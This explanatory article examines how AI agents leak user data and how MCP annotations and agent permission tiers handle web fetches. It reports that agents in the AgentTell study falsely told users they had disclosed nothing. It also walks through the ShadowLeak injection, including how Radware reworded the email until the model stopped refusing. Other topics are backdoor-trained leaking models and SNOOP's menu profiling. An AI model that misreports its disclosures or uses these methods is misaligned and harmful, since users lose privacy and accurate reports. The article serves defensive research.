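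A product's safeguards can also stop attacks that would succeed against the model alone. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's May 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.8, reports that attacks on the company's browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without the safeguards and 0.5% with them. For the later Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 test scenarios. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and attackers might try methods the tests don't include.

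*Silent Egress* shows that once a model follows the planted instruction, its request carries the data regardless of the model's size, and a monitor that reads only the final answer will miss the leak. The testbed can't show how often a current model would follow the instruction.

### ShadowLeak, a case in a commercial product

Radware, a security company that sells protection for agents, showed the same sequence in its ShadowLeak demonstration, using a product available to millions of people. The product was Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature OpenAI launched in February 2025 that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Users could connect it to Gmail. Radware sent a test mailbox an email about a staff restructuring, with instructions to the agent in the email's code. The mailbox also held a message from a personnel department with an employee's name and address.

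The user then asked for research on the day's emails. The agent read both messages, put the name and address into a URL on the attacker's server and opened it. ChatGPT didn't ask the user for confirmation, and nothing appeared on the screen. Radware used invented data and describes no theft from a real user. It warns, however, that the same method could reach any source connected to Deep Research, including Google Drive, Outlook, Microsoft Teams and GitHub.

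At first, the model refused direct requests to send personal data to an outside address. Even after Radware got it to open the address, it sometimes left the data out. Radware rewrote the email several times until the agent encoded the data before sending it, so the software handling the request received only a string of letters and digits. The final version worked every time, though Radware doesn't say how many runs it made. According to a Radware advisory, a simpler version worked about half the time.

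The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a list of permitted sites enforced on the customer's own network would not have blocked it. OpenAI restricted where images in a chat could come from, but Radware found no comparable restriction on the addresses the agent opened itself.

Radware reported the problem on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on September 3. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI tried to stop attacks of this kind by allowing ChatGPT to open addresses only exactly as it received them, with nothing added. The model could therefore no longer write private data into an address.

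In late September, Radware reported that an attacker could get around the new rule by reading data from the agent's choice of pages. OpenAI fixed this on December 16. In January 2026, it described a further check that lets ChatGPT automatically open only addresses an independent crawler has already found on the public web. In July, Willison (2026) described a gap in Claude's fetch tool that also let an attacker read data from the agent's choice of links.

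### A leak without a poisoned page

These attacks all start with text the agent reads, but someone can also train the behaviour into the model itself. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained models to respond to ordinary words on a chosen topic by looking up the user's stored details and sending them out in a GET request that resembles a normal search. Because the trigger is ordinary words, a scanner for planted instructions would find none in the user's question.

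## What page choices, order and timing reveal without any hidden text

An agent that opens addresses exactly as it found them can still leak data, because its choice of which ones to open depends on what it has read. Suppose the user's mail mentions a tax investigation and the agent opens a public help page on the subject. The address is the same for every visitor, but the page's owner learns that someone's agent had a reason to open it.

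### Search queries as disclosure

An agent can reveal private information to a search provider just by searching. If a user asks whether her employer can dismiss her while she is on sick leave with depression, the model will probably include her sick leave and depression in the query because those details make the search more useful.

Sometimes people other than the search provider can see an agent's queries. Jacobs, in *A ChatGPT glitch just leaked private prompts into Google Search Console*, reports that website owners found whole ChatGPT prompts, some about personal problems, in Search Console, which lists the searches in which their pages appeared. Jason Packer, who runs an analytics firm, and the consultant Slobodan Manić traced the leak to a bug in one version of the ChatGPT prompt box, which apparently added a ChatGPT web address to each query before ChatGPT searched Google. Google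 split the address into words such as "openai" and "chatgpt", and sites that ranked highly for those words could see the prompts. OpenAI said it had fixed a glitch that briefly affected a small number of searches, but it declined to elaborate, so the explanation rests on Packer and Manić's tests.

In August 2026, Search Engine Journal's *The AI Conversations Leaking Into Your Search Console* described a similar effect in AI Mode, a chatbot inside Google Search. Google counts each follow-up message as a new query, so the owner of a page cited in the reply may find "yes go on" among the queries in Search Console. The article reports 1,127 such queries over 16 months on one site and notes that Google anonymises most of the conversation. The visible fragments reveal little, but a more personal message could appear in the same way.

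Queries that look harmless one at a time can reveal more together. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,001 research tasks, most of which made an agent alternate between a company's private documents and the public web. A second language model, acting as an observer, saw only the agent's web queries, in order, and tried to work out what the documents said. In one example, the agent searches twice for a retailer's traffic growth in 2020, then runs a search on another subject that contains the figure 15%. Someone who reads all three queries can guess that the retailer's traffic grew by 15%, a figure the agent had found in an internal document.

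With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. A prompt warning the model about leaks lowered this to 25.5%, mainly because the model searched less. The warning had little effect on some other models. Training the model only to answer correctly raised its success rate from 48.7% to 59.3%, but also raised the leak rate to 51.8%. When Gurung and colleagues also penalised queries that leaked information during training, leaks fell to 6.5% and success stayed at 58.1%. This model searched more often than the original, but it named the company in 16.8% of its queries, down from 42.9%.

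Gurung and colleagues call their set-up a stress test. They designed the tasks so that web searches would depend on private facts, and the observer saw one task's queries with no other traffic. The leak rate also depends on the observer's skill. On the same 100 tasks, the usual observer found leaks in 38.3% of the original model's runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 found them in 52.0%.

### How much a choice can carry

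A behavioural channel carries information through which requests an agent makes, how many, in what order and when, rather than through their text. If a page offers k links and the agent opens one, the page's owner can distinguish at most k cases, or log₂ k bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. A choice among four links carries up to 2 bits, and a choice among sixteen carries up to 4. Four rounds of four links carry up to 8 bits, enough to distinguish 256 cases. The agent leaks this much only if all the cases are equally likely beforehand and it always picks the link that matches the true case.

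An agent's choice among four links reveals at most two bits, far less than an address the model can write itself. A 40-character access key contains about 240 bits, so extracting it would take 120 such choices. The attacker would also need to plant an instruction telling the model which link stands for which part of the key, as in the attacks on ChatGPT and Claude that read data from the agent's choice of pages. Facts about a person often take far fewer bits, and the agent may reveal them without a planted instruction because they can determine which page is useful.

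For example, a user's father takes medicine for Parkinson's disease and has started gambling, and the user asks an agent whether the two are connected. The agent visits a health site with 256 articles, sorted into menus of four:

| Links the site offers | Link the agent opens | Articles still possible | Bits revealed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, brain and nerves, skin, digestion | Brain and nerves | 64 | 2 |
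| Stroke, epilepsy, migraine, Parkinson's disease | Parkinson's disease | 16 | 4 |
| Symptoms, medicines, exercise, care at home | Medicines | 4 | 6 |
| Missed doses, nausea, sleepiness, compulsive gambling | Compulsive gambling | 1 | 8 |

The site's log now contains four fixed addresses that any visitor could have opened, but together they reveal the question. A person browsing the site would leave the same record, but would know which links they had clicked. An agent may have taken the diagnosis from an email, and its user may see only the answer. The site's owner can connect the requests to the family only if they also carry something that identifies the user, such as a login cookie.

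### Agents told to keep a secret

*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents give away a private fact through the options they choose. In each task, an agent read a record about the user on one site and then ran an errand on another. The second site offered one option for each possible value of the secret, plus a general option that completed the errand without revealing it. The user had told the agent not to tell any website about their other accounts or personal details. In one task, the agent learned which organisation the user belonged to, such as a trade union, and then registered them for a community event. It could have registered them as an individual, but in 90.3% of sessions it registered them through their organisation.

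Across 20 kinds of secret and six models, agents chose the option that matched the secret in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. They chose a given option only 1.2% of the time when it didn't match the user's secret, so a general preference for certain links can't explain the result. In 18.1% of sessions, the agent had written in its notes that it wouldn't share what it had learned, but it still revealed the secret in 56.7% of them.

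In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent also falsely told the user in its final answer that it had disclosed no personal or account information. One agent running on Claude opened a site's guide to the Premium plan, then told the user it had used the plan's name only "internally to pick the correct guide to open".

Some of these choices are what a helpful assistant would normally make, since a Premium customer probably wants the Premium guide. They count as failures here because the user had asked for privacy and the general option would have been enough. The agents rarely revealed the user's bank or health provider, but often revealed the user's occupation or subscription plan. Shahriar and colleagues used simple, made-up sites and kept the agent's full history in its context, so the rates could differ on real sites or in products that clear the history between tasks.

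### Menus designed by an attacker

An attacker can learn more by designing the choices. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, built a system called SNOOP that shows an agent a series of menus and works out the user's question from the links it opens. The attacker can't change the agent and sees only the requests that reach their own website. They must first get a link to that site, such as a pointer to further references, onto a page the agent visits during its task. Neither the link nor the menus include a request for private data.

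In the paper's example, a user asks why influenza can be deadlier than COVID-19 for children. While reading a medical page about immune responses, the agent follows a link to the attacker's site, which offers references on clinical outcomes or biological mechanisms. The agent opens biological mechanisms, then chooses immune response over disease development from the next menu. The log contains only requests for `/ref/B` and `/ref/B1`, but the attacker can tell from them what the agent is researching.

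Liang and colleagues first compared six signals that such a site could record. In each trial, the site offered four topics, one of which matched what the agent needed, and the attacker tried to identify it from the requests alone:

| Signal | What the server records | Most it can carry | Trials that produced a signal | Correct topic when there was a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Whether a request arrives | 1 bit | 95.8% | 89.6% |
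| Choice | Which address the agent requests | 2 bits | 98.7% | 93.8% |
| Count | How many requests it makes | 2 bits | 90.2% | 73.5% |
| Order | The order in which it requests three files | 2.6 bits | 94.1% | 67.9% |
| Timing | How long it waits before a request | 2 bits | 87.3% | 58.6% |
| Size | How much of a file it requests | 2 bits | 41.5% | 62.4% |

The choice signal worked best because the agent only had to choose which page to open. The presence signal was nearly as accurate but needed two rounds to distinguish four topics. The other signals are easier to disturb, since software may reuse a stored copy instead of repeating a request, send several requests at once or wait for a slow network. The size signal works only if the agent requests part of a file. That signal appeared in fewer than half the trials, so overall the attacker found the right topic about 26% of the time, compared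 with 25% for random guessing.

Longer menus made the attack less reliable. Accuracy for the choice signal fell from 93.8% with four distinct topics to 50% with sixteen. If the agent picks the right link from a menu of k with probability a, and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong links, one choice carries log₂ k + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(k − 1)) bits. That is about 1.6 bits for the menu of four and 1.0 for the menu of sixteen, so several short menus reveal more than one long menu. When Liang and colleagues tried to identify a topic four levels of detail down, a series of menus succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 14% for a single menu.

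SNOOP therefore starts with broad subjects and offers narrower ones under whichever link the agent opens. It saves its progress between visits and tries another route if the agent ignores a menu. A language model then writes the question that best fits the path the agent took and combines the results of several questions into a profile of the user.

Liang and colleagues tested SNOOP on four agents (Codex, OpenHands, IterResearch and Open Deep Research), each with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The agents worked on 500 questions from the StackExchange forums and 378 turns of conversation based on 26 user personas. For the forum questions, precision (the share of the attacker's findings that were correct) was 0.87, and recall (the share of the true facts that the attacker found) was 0.92. The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall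 are high, was 0.89. For the conversations, F1 was 0.79 for individual questions and 0.80 for user profiles.

These F1 scores leave out complete failures and cover only the 94% of forum questions and 83% of conversation turns for which the agents left a readable trail. In a separate test of Codex with GPT-5.5, Liang and colleagues scored failures as zero, and F1 on the forum questions was still 0.81. It fell to 0.10 when they replaced the agent's choices with random ones, so SNOOP's accuracy depended on those choices.

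Four existing defences barely helped, and none lowered F1 by more than 0.03. One marks text from the web as untrusted, one filters what enters and leaves the tools, one checks each tool call against the user's task, and one tracks confidential information through the system. An agent that opens a relevant reference isn't sending sensitive text or straying from its task, so these defences are unlikely to block it. The defence that tracks confidential information could refuse every fetch influenced by the user's question, but then the agent could hardly browse for the user.

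Liang and colleagues also planted instructions in the stored pages that explicitly told the agents to send private data. These succeeded in only 0.38% of trials, so an agent can resist direct instructions to leak data and still be vulnerable to SNOOP. The user might not notice the attack, because the answers remain mostly complete. In the test of Codex with GPT-5.5, they covered 87% of the concepts in the reference answers, compared with 93% without the attack.

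The attack's main limit is that a real attacker would have to get a link onto pages that many agents visit. Liang and colleagues ran preliminary tests to find pages that agents opened early in their tasks, then put the link on about 2,600 of the 42,000 pages in their stored copy of the web. The scores therefore show what an attacker can learn from prepared pages, but not how often agents would reach such pages on the real web. A popular site could profile its visitors' agents without this difficulty because it could arrange its own links.

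### Observers who see only the traffic

Someone watching the network, such as an internet provider, can learn from an agent's choices without running a website, because they can usually see the host names the agent visits. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, tested what a language model could infer from those names. Research agents reveal many of them, because they visit roughly 70 to 140 domains for a single question.

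Jeong and colleagues showed a language model five lists of visited domains, each with the question behind it, then asked it to infer the question behind a new list. On a scale from 0 to 1, its reconstructions scored 0.77 for matching the original question's purpose and 0.52 for matching its subject. An observer would therefore often learn what kind of thing the user wanted, but less often the exact subject. Adding the time of each visit did not consistently improve the results. The test used only 20 questions, and another language model scored the reconstructions.

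Patterns over several days can reveal more about the person. From seven sessions per user, the model inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits with high accuracy, especially health insurance and employment status. However, the users were synthetic, and a language model generated their questions using some of the traits, so real questions might reveal less.

These agents ran on the user's own machine, which people may choose for privacy because it keeps the prompt away from a vendor. But the page requests then go over the user's own connection, where the internet provider can see them. Jeong and colleagues assumed the user had no VPN, a service that would route the traffic through another company and hide the host names from the provider.

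An observer near the user of a hosted agent sees only encrypted traffic between the user and the vendor, but the pattern of that traffic can be recognisable. A web search, for example, may produce one burst of data during retrieval and another during the summary. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a classifier trained on the number, size and timing of data packets. It identified which of 50 specialised agents a user was talking to, with an F1 score of 0.866.

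People in different jobs tend to use different agents, so Zhang and colleagues also tried to infer which of 12 broad job categories each user belonged to. The correct category was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in jobs well suited to language models, and for 58.9% of simulated users across all jobs. It was among the top three for 69.1% of 49 real people, who supplied their preferences among agents. Three random guesses would include the correct category 25% of the time.

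Liang and colleagues ran both methods on their own tasks and got weaker results, especially on the conversations. Inference from domain names reached an F1 of 0.73 for the broad subject of forum questions but 0.08 for groups of personal traits. AgentPrint's first guess was right for 43% of forum questions and 16% of conversations. The team had to adapt both methods to the new tasks, which may have reduced accuracy.

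### Hiding the choice

An agent can hide its choice by making other requests that don't depend on the user's question. Jeong and colleagues ran invented questions alongside the real one, and with five decoys the score for recovering the real question's purpose fell from 0.77 to about 0.57. Visiting only a tenth of the domains also lowered the score, to 0.61. The agent's reports were still rated almost as useful as before (8.54, compared with 8.55), which means much of the browsing had exposed the user without improving the answer.

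Liang and colleagues propose Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval, which fetches more pages than the agent needs. When the agent opens a page, the software fetches and stores every page linked from it, whatever the user asked. The agent then chooses among the stored copies, so its choice doesn't produce a request. If the agent needs something that isn't stored, the software fetches it together with randomly selected pages, in shuffled order.

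In the Parkinson's example, the software would fetch all four sections from the first menu for every user, so that round would reveal nothing about the question. Hiding the later choices completely would mean fetching every page on every level, or 340 pages instead of four. Liang and colleagues' random selection fetches fewer pages, but they still include the ones the agent needs.

The method cut F1 to 0.39 for both forum questions and user profiles. Nearly all the drop came from precision, which fell from 0.87 to 0.29 on the forum questions, while recall hardly changed (0.92 to 0.91). For the profiles, recall rose from 0.87 to 0.99. SNOOP still recovered almost all the true facts, but mixed them with many false ones. An attacker who knew about the method might be able to tell the two apart by linking a user's sessions, since the user's real interests would recur more often than random topics.

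The software fetched 27.9 pages per forum question instead of 6.5, and 26.4 per conversation turn instead of 5.9. The models processed 1.1 to 1.3 times as much text and took 1.3 times as long, with running time on the forum questions rising from 224 to 285 seconds. Websites would also have to serve more than four times as many pages.

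## Why "read-only" is the wrong label for a fetch tool

The program that runs an agent has to decide whether to allow each fetch before any data leaves the machine. Some programs base this decision on tool annotations, which are labels that describe a tool's behaviour. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting tools to agents, defines a small set of these labels. Even if every label on a fetch tool is accurate, the tool can still send out a line of the user's mail without showing a dialog to ask for approval.

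### The four hints

In MCP's vocabulary, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the agent's software that connects to it. An MCP server may run on the user's own machine or belong to a company elsewhere on the internet. It sends the client a list of its tools, with a description of each, the form its arguments must take and any annotations its author added. In its schema, the Model Context Protocol (2025) defines four true-or-false hints about behaviour:

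| Hint | Meaning of "true" | Default | Honest value for a fetch tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | true |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates, not only additions | true | no meaning if the tool is read-only |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect on the environment | false | no meaning if the tool is read-only |
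| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities | true | true |

When a tool omits a hint, a cautious default applies, so a client should treat an unlabelled tool as one that may delete data and contact external systems. Many MCP servers ship without annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

The tools section of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server could label a tool read-only and then use it to delete the user's files. When the annotations were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how clients could use a flag they couldn't trust. The maintainers chose to call every annotation a hint and let each client choose how much to rely on it. According to the March 2026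 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, most clients trust a server because the user chose to install it.

Distrust protects the user against a false label, but a fetch tool causes trouble with a true one.

### What the label leaves out

Ola Hungerford (olaservo, 2026), an MCP maintainer, wrote labelling rules for the project's example server. Her rules set `readOnlyHint` to true for tools that only return data without side effects, and `openWorldHint` to true for tools that deal with external systems, such as by fetching URLs. A plain fetch tool therefore gets true for both.

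MCP developers interpret the read-only hint much as the HTTP standard defines "safe". A fetch adds a line to the other server's log, but the line doesn't count as a modification because the client didn't ask for it. The schema doesn't define "environment", so one could argue that the log line modifies the tool's environment. But if the word covered other people's log files, almost no tool that uses a network could be read-only, and the hint would no longer distinguish a page fetch from a file upload.

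The hints about destruction and repetition don't apply to read-only tools, so the client has only `readOnlyHint` and `openWorldHint` to go on. The March post gives skipping the confirmation dialog as an example of sensible client behaviour for a read-only tool from a trusted server. *Tool Annotations*, the MCP server documentation from the sales software company Outreach, goes further and defines `readOnlyHint: true` as "safe to auto-approve". That may be reasonable for Outreach's own tools, which send their arguments to a company that already holds the customer's records. Applied to all tools, though, the definition would also approve a fetch from an attacker's server.

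The specification recommends that clients show a tool's inputs to the user before calling it, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". The confirmation dialog is the obvious place to show them, but a client that skips this dialog for read-only tools also skips it for fetch tools labeled read-only.

The remaining hint is `openWorldHint`. In the March post, the maintainers explain that it concerns where a tool reaches and what its output might bring back, and they advise clients to check the output for untrusted content. This is good advice about planted instructions, but the check happens after the address has been sent. The post also includes a sample policy that uses the hint to limit outgoing data, by blocking open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. A client's developer could therefore read the hint as a warning about outgoing data, but the definition doesn't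 require that reading.

Algis Dumbris (2026) argues in *MCP Tool Annotations* that `openWorldHint` mixes up two risks, taking in untrusted text and sending data out. For example, two tools can both be open-world but carry different risks. One uploads a file and returns only "done", so it sends out a lot of data and brings back nothing of interest. The other returns the same news headlines to every user, so it brings in outside text and sends almost nothing.

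The hint also depends on where the author draws the line between inside and outside, such as at the user's machine or at the company network. Outreach marks all its tools as open-world because they contact Outreach's own systems. A client that asked for confirmation before every open-world call would interrupt the user for a routine customer record lookup as well as for a fetch from an unknown site.

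### Two questions, four kinds of tool

A permission system needs separate answers to two questions: whether a tool changes anything, and whether it sends data to outsiders. "Outsiders" here means anyone other than the user, the user's organisation and the companies they have already chosen to run the agent and store their data. Six common tools then fall into place as follows:

| | Sends nothing to outsiders | Sends data to outsiders |
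|---|---|---|
| **Changes nothing** | Reading a local file; querying an internal database | Fetching a web page; searching the web |
| **Changes something** | Deleting a file | Sending mail to someone outside |

`readOnlyHint` distinguishes the rows of this table, but no MCP hint does the same for the columns, so a client that relies on `readOnlyHint` will treat the web fetch like the local file read.

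The classification of some tools depends on the set-up. If an internal database is rented from a supplier, the supplier receives every query, though usually under contract. An email to a colleague changes a mailbox without disclosing anything to an outsider.

Any remote tool that looks something up for the model belongs in the right-hand column, whether or not it uses a browser. The specification's introductory example of a tool is `get_weather`, which takes a city name or postcode. It only reads, but each request reveals the user's current or planned location to whoever runs the weather service.

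### "No write down"

A computer security model from the early 1970s describes this. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation developed it for the US Air Force to represent a computer that holds documents at several levels of secrecy. Its two best-known rules are "no read up", which lets a program read a file only if the file's level is no higher than the program's, and "no write down", which lets a program write to a file only if the file's level is no lower than the program's.

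"No write down" is a less obvious rule than "no read up". It restricts the programs run by an officer with a secret clearance, however trustworthy she is, because one of them might contain hidden code that copies secrets into a public file while it does its visible job. An agent that has followed a planted instruction is like that program, except that its hidden instructions came from a web page.

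Bell and LaPadula's model lets a program with secret data read a public file, because information then flows only upwards, from public to secret. That works on a single computer, where the operating system hands over the file and the file's owner learns nothing. On the web, an agent can't read a page without first sending the page's owner a message, so a fetch is both a read from the public level and a write to it. For confidentiality, any request whose arguments the model chooses is a write to whoever receives it.

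Arguments can also reach people other than the tool's operator. The July 2026 revision of MCP lets a server mark some of a tool's parameters so that the client copies their values into HTTP headers, where proxies and load balancers can read them without opening the request body. Under the specification, developers should not mark parameters meant for passwords or personal data. But developers mark parameters before the model fills them in, so the model can still put sensitive data in a marked parameter.

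Taken strictly, "no write down" would forbid an agent that has read anything private from browsing at all. Bell and LaPadula addressed a similar problem with "trusted subjects", programs exempt from the rule because someone had judged that they wouldn't misuse the exemption. Current language models are poor candidates because nobody can yet rule out that they will follow planted instructions. The rule shows that a fetch needs the same scrutiny as a write, but it doesn't determine which fetches to allow.

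### A fetch with nothing to choose

The argument depends on the model choosing something, so it should fail when there is nothing to choose. Suppose an agent opens the same public weather page at seven every morning, whatever else is going on. The site's operator can tell that somebody's software requests the page daily from a certain IP address, but learns nothing about the user's mail, because the request would have been the same if the mailbox had held different messages. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer based a formal definition of security on this comparison, which they called noninterference.

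That fetch is effectively a read for this purpose, and a dialog before it would waste the user's time. But a fixed address is harmless only if the decision to request it and the time of the request are also fixed. If the agent opens the page only on days when the user's calendar shows a trip, the request reveals the trip even though the address never changes.

MCP tools already come with a description of how much the model can choose, in the schema for their arguments. A tool without parameters can have a schema that accepts only an empty set of arguments, which is the form the specification recommends. A schema can also restrict an argument to a list of permitted values. The limit on what the model can write into one call follows from this:

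| What the schema lets the model choose | Example | Most that the arguments of one call can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Today's forecast for a fixed city | 0 bits |
| One of 16 listed values | The forecast for one of 16 cities | 4 bits |
| Free text, up to 8,000 characters | A general fetch tool | about 48,000 bits |

The existence and timing of the call can reveal a little more than each row shows. The limits hold only if the client checks the arguments against the schema before sending them, because a remote MCP server can check them only after receiving them. The schema also covers only what the model writes, so an MCP server with its own access to the user's account could add anything to its requests. Within those bounds, a client can learn more about disclosure from the schema than from any of the four hints.

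A general fetch tool, which accepts any address, belongs in the bottom row. An annotation applies to the whole tool rather than to a single call, so it has to cover the worst address the model might write. `readOnlyHint: true` more or less covers the worst case for changes, but not for disclosure.

### Proposals for better labels

By March 2026, MCP users had filed five formal proposals for new annotations or something close to them:

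| Proposal | Subject | Status in March 2026 | On the April 2026 agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913 | Trust and sensitivity | Draft | Yes, as a draft |
| SEP-1984 | Comprehensive annotations for governance and user experience | Draft | Yes, as a draft |
| SEP-1561 | `unsafeOutputHint` | Proposal | No |
| SEP-1560 | `secretHint` | Proposal | No |
| SEP-1487 | `trustedHint` | Proposal | No |

The agenda belongs to a group set up to discuss annotations. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, counts six proposals and lists four as under active discussion, though the list isn't exhaustive. The other two on the list are a proposal for "preflight checks" and one about model preferences. The group can only make recommendations, and its open questions include whether MCP needs any more fixed annotations.

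Judging by their names, `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint` concern a tool's output, what is secret and whom to trust, and none labels the arguments a tool sends out. SEP-1913, by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, comes closer to doing so. Kapil Sharma of Microsoft, posting as kapil8811, wrote trial code for it in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. The code lets an MCP server declare how sensitive its data is and where a tool's inputs and outputs go. A server could then declare that a fetch tool's input goes to the public internet.

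*SEP-1862* (Morrow, writing as SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposes a preflight check, in which a client asks the MCP server for annotations specific to one call and otherwise falls back on the fixed annotations. A fetch tool might then return one label for the company's own documentation and another for an unknown site. But the client would have to send the call's arguments to the server, so if the server is remote, the check itself discloses the address to be fetched, at least to the server's operator.

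Participants in a March 2026 discussion on the MCP repository considered the most direct remedy, an `egressHint`. Dumbris describes it as marking tools that can transmit data outside the system's boundary. His examples are sending email, uploading files and publishing content, but not fetching a page. Tool authors with the same examples in mind might well leave the hint off their fetch tools. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes the hint more broadly, as covering any tool that can send data externally, which would include a fetch. The definition would have to mention arguments explicitly to settle whether fetch tools need the hint.

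Dumbris expected `egressHint` to reach a future version of the specification, in a post that also promotes MCPProxy, a product that uses annotations to route tool calls. The hint hasn't been added so far. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the four hints in the July revision. The protocol's website also lists accepted and final proposals, with entries up to October 2026, and none are about annotations. That list leaves out drafts, so it doesn't show whether work on annotation proposals has stalled.

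### The case for few hints

The maintainers have deliberately kept the set of annotations small. In the March post, they ask what a client would do differently because of any new annotation. Jonathan Hefner, one of the maintainers, had asked the same question about an early draft of the governance proposal and couldn't see an answer. The maintainers also point out that developers can first try a new label privately, in a field that MCP reserves for custom metadata, and return with evidence that it works.

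The maintainers' weightier argument is that hints can't guarantee what a tool will do, because an MCP server can lie about any hint and a hint doesn't stop a tool from doing anything. If a user needs to be certain that a tool can't exfiltrate data, the maintainers want that certainty to come from network controls or a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs). The *Silent Egress* experiment supports them, since its list of permitted domains worked even when the model had obeyed the planted instruction.

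An `egressHint` would pass the maintainers' test of usefulness, because a client could let fetches run freely until the agent had read something private, then ask the user before each later fetch. Clients would also need to trust it less than `readOnlyHint`, since wrongly believing `egressHint: true` only causes an unnecessary dialog, while wrongly believing `readOnlyHint: true` removes a safeguard. A tool that wrongly declared `egressHint: false` would still be dangerous. Treating a missing hint as `true` would help with tool authors who forget to set it, but not with those who lie.

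The argument about guarantees is right, but it applies equally to `readOnlyHint`, which clients already use to remove dialogs. The maintainers call confirmation prompts the most common use of annotations. As long as one hint can remove a dialog and no hint can restore it when data is leaving, the small set of hints makes clients more likely to let fetches through. Clients could correct this without a new hint by skipping the dialog only when a tool is both read-only and not open-world, but users would then see many needless prompts about tools such as Outreach's.

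### Risk belongs to the session

Even a perfect label for the fetch tool would not cover the risk of combining it with other tools. Suppose an agent has one tool that searches the user's mail and another that fetches web pages. Both are truthfully read-only, but together they complete the lethal trifecta, and a client that skips the confirmation dialog for read-only tools would never ask the user for approval.

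Whether a fetch tool is dangerous depends on the session, meaning the tools the agent can call and everything it has read since the user's request. The same tool can be harmless at first and become dangerous once the agent has searched the user's mailbox, because the agent can then put the user's mail in a web address it fetches. This happens without any change to the tool or its annotations. In a product with memory, the model's context may contain private data from the first step, so the tool may never be harmless.

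The maintainers' example of a dangerous combination is an attack that researchers demonstrated with a Google Calendar entry. Someone planted instructions in an event's description, an MCP calendar server passed the text to the agent, and the agent followed the instructions using a tool that runs code on the user's machine. Reading a calendar seems harmless, and a label on the calendar tool couldn't have mentioned the code tool, which came from elsewhere.

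SEP-1913 proposes a way to track this. As Dumbris describes it, each result would carry its own label, and a session's sensitivity could rise as the agent read more but never fall. Security engineers call this rule a high-water mark. ADEPT-50, a US military time-sharing system, treated the classification of a user's session in a similar way in the late 1960s. Once a session reached a high mark, the agent could be barred from fetching.

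The agent's own software would have to keep the mark. The July revision removed sessions from the protocol, so each request to an MCP server now stands alone. It also forbids a server to change its list of tools as a side effect of other requests on the same connection, so a server can't withdraw its fetch tool because the agent has opened a confidential file. The server probably wouldn't have a record of the file anyway if the agent read it through another company's tool. Only the client handles every call and result, so it is the only part of MCP that can detect when a fetch is no longer harmless.

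## How agent products rank browsing among their risk levels

Claude Code, Codex and ChatGPT sort tool calls into risk tiers. The tier determines whether a call runs automatically, waits for the user's approval, goes to a second model for review, or fails.

Anthropic and OpenAI both rank a live web fetch as riskier than reading a local file, so neither approves every fetch just because it is read-only. But both explain some of their risk tiers by whether an action changes something. A developer who copied that explanation instead of the tiers could approve fetches that Anthropic or OpenAI would stop.

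### Claude Code in Manual mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It reads and edits the files in a project folder and runs shell commands, and in Manual mode it stops for the user's approval before the riskier calls. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* has three tiers:

| Tier | Asks first | How long "don't ask again" lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only tools, such as file reads and text search | No | Not needed |
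| Shell commands | Yes | Permanently, for that project and command |
| File changes | Yes | Until the session ends |

The table has no row for web tools. As of September 2026, Anthropic's *Tools reference* marks both of the agent's web tools, WebFetch and WebSearch, as needing permission in Manual mode, while the tools that read and search local files need none inside the project folder. Someone who knew only the table's tiers might group a fetch with the file reads, since it isn't a shell command and edits no file.

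If a user chooses to stop getting permission prompts for a domain, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to every later session in the same repository. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. The permission that can leak data therefore lasts longer than the one that can change files, even though a programmer can usually undo a bad edit with version control but can't take back a leaked password.

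A saved rule checks only the host name in an address. Suppose a user allows `docs.example.com` so that the agent can read an installation guide. A month later, the agent can request any address on that host without asking, even one with a line from a configuration file in its query string. The risk is small if a reputable software company runs the site, but larger if anyone can open an account there and see who visits their pages.

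Anthropic has closed some gaps in these rules. A rule for `example.com` doesn't cover its subdomains unless the user adds them, and a rule for `example.*` doesn't match `example.evil.com`, which an attacker could register. If a page redirects to a different host, WebFetch reports the new address instead of following it, and the model has to make another call, which goes through the same checks. WebFetch can open a built-in list of documentation sites without a prompt, though users can block these sites or require one.

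The rules for WebSearch are coarser because a user can only allow or deny the whole tool. All queries go to Anthropic's search service, so there is no destination to choose. But the tool may refine a search on its own and send up to eight queries per call, so a user who approves a call may not have seen every query it will send. With a limit of 200 calls per session, the tool can send up to 1,600 queries.

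ReadMcpResourceTool, one of the tools that run without a permission prompt, can also send data out. It reads a resource, such as a document, from a connected MCP server at an address the model supplies. If the server belongs to another company, that company receives the address, including any data the model put in it. This is less risky than fetching from a stranger's server, because the user chose to connect this one.

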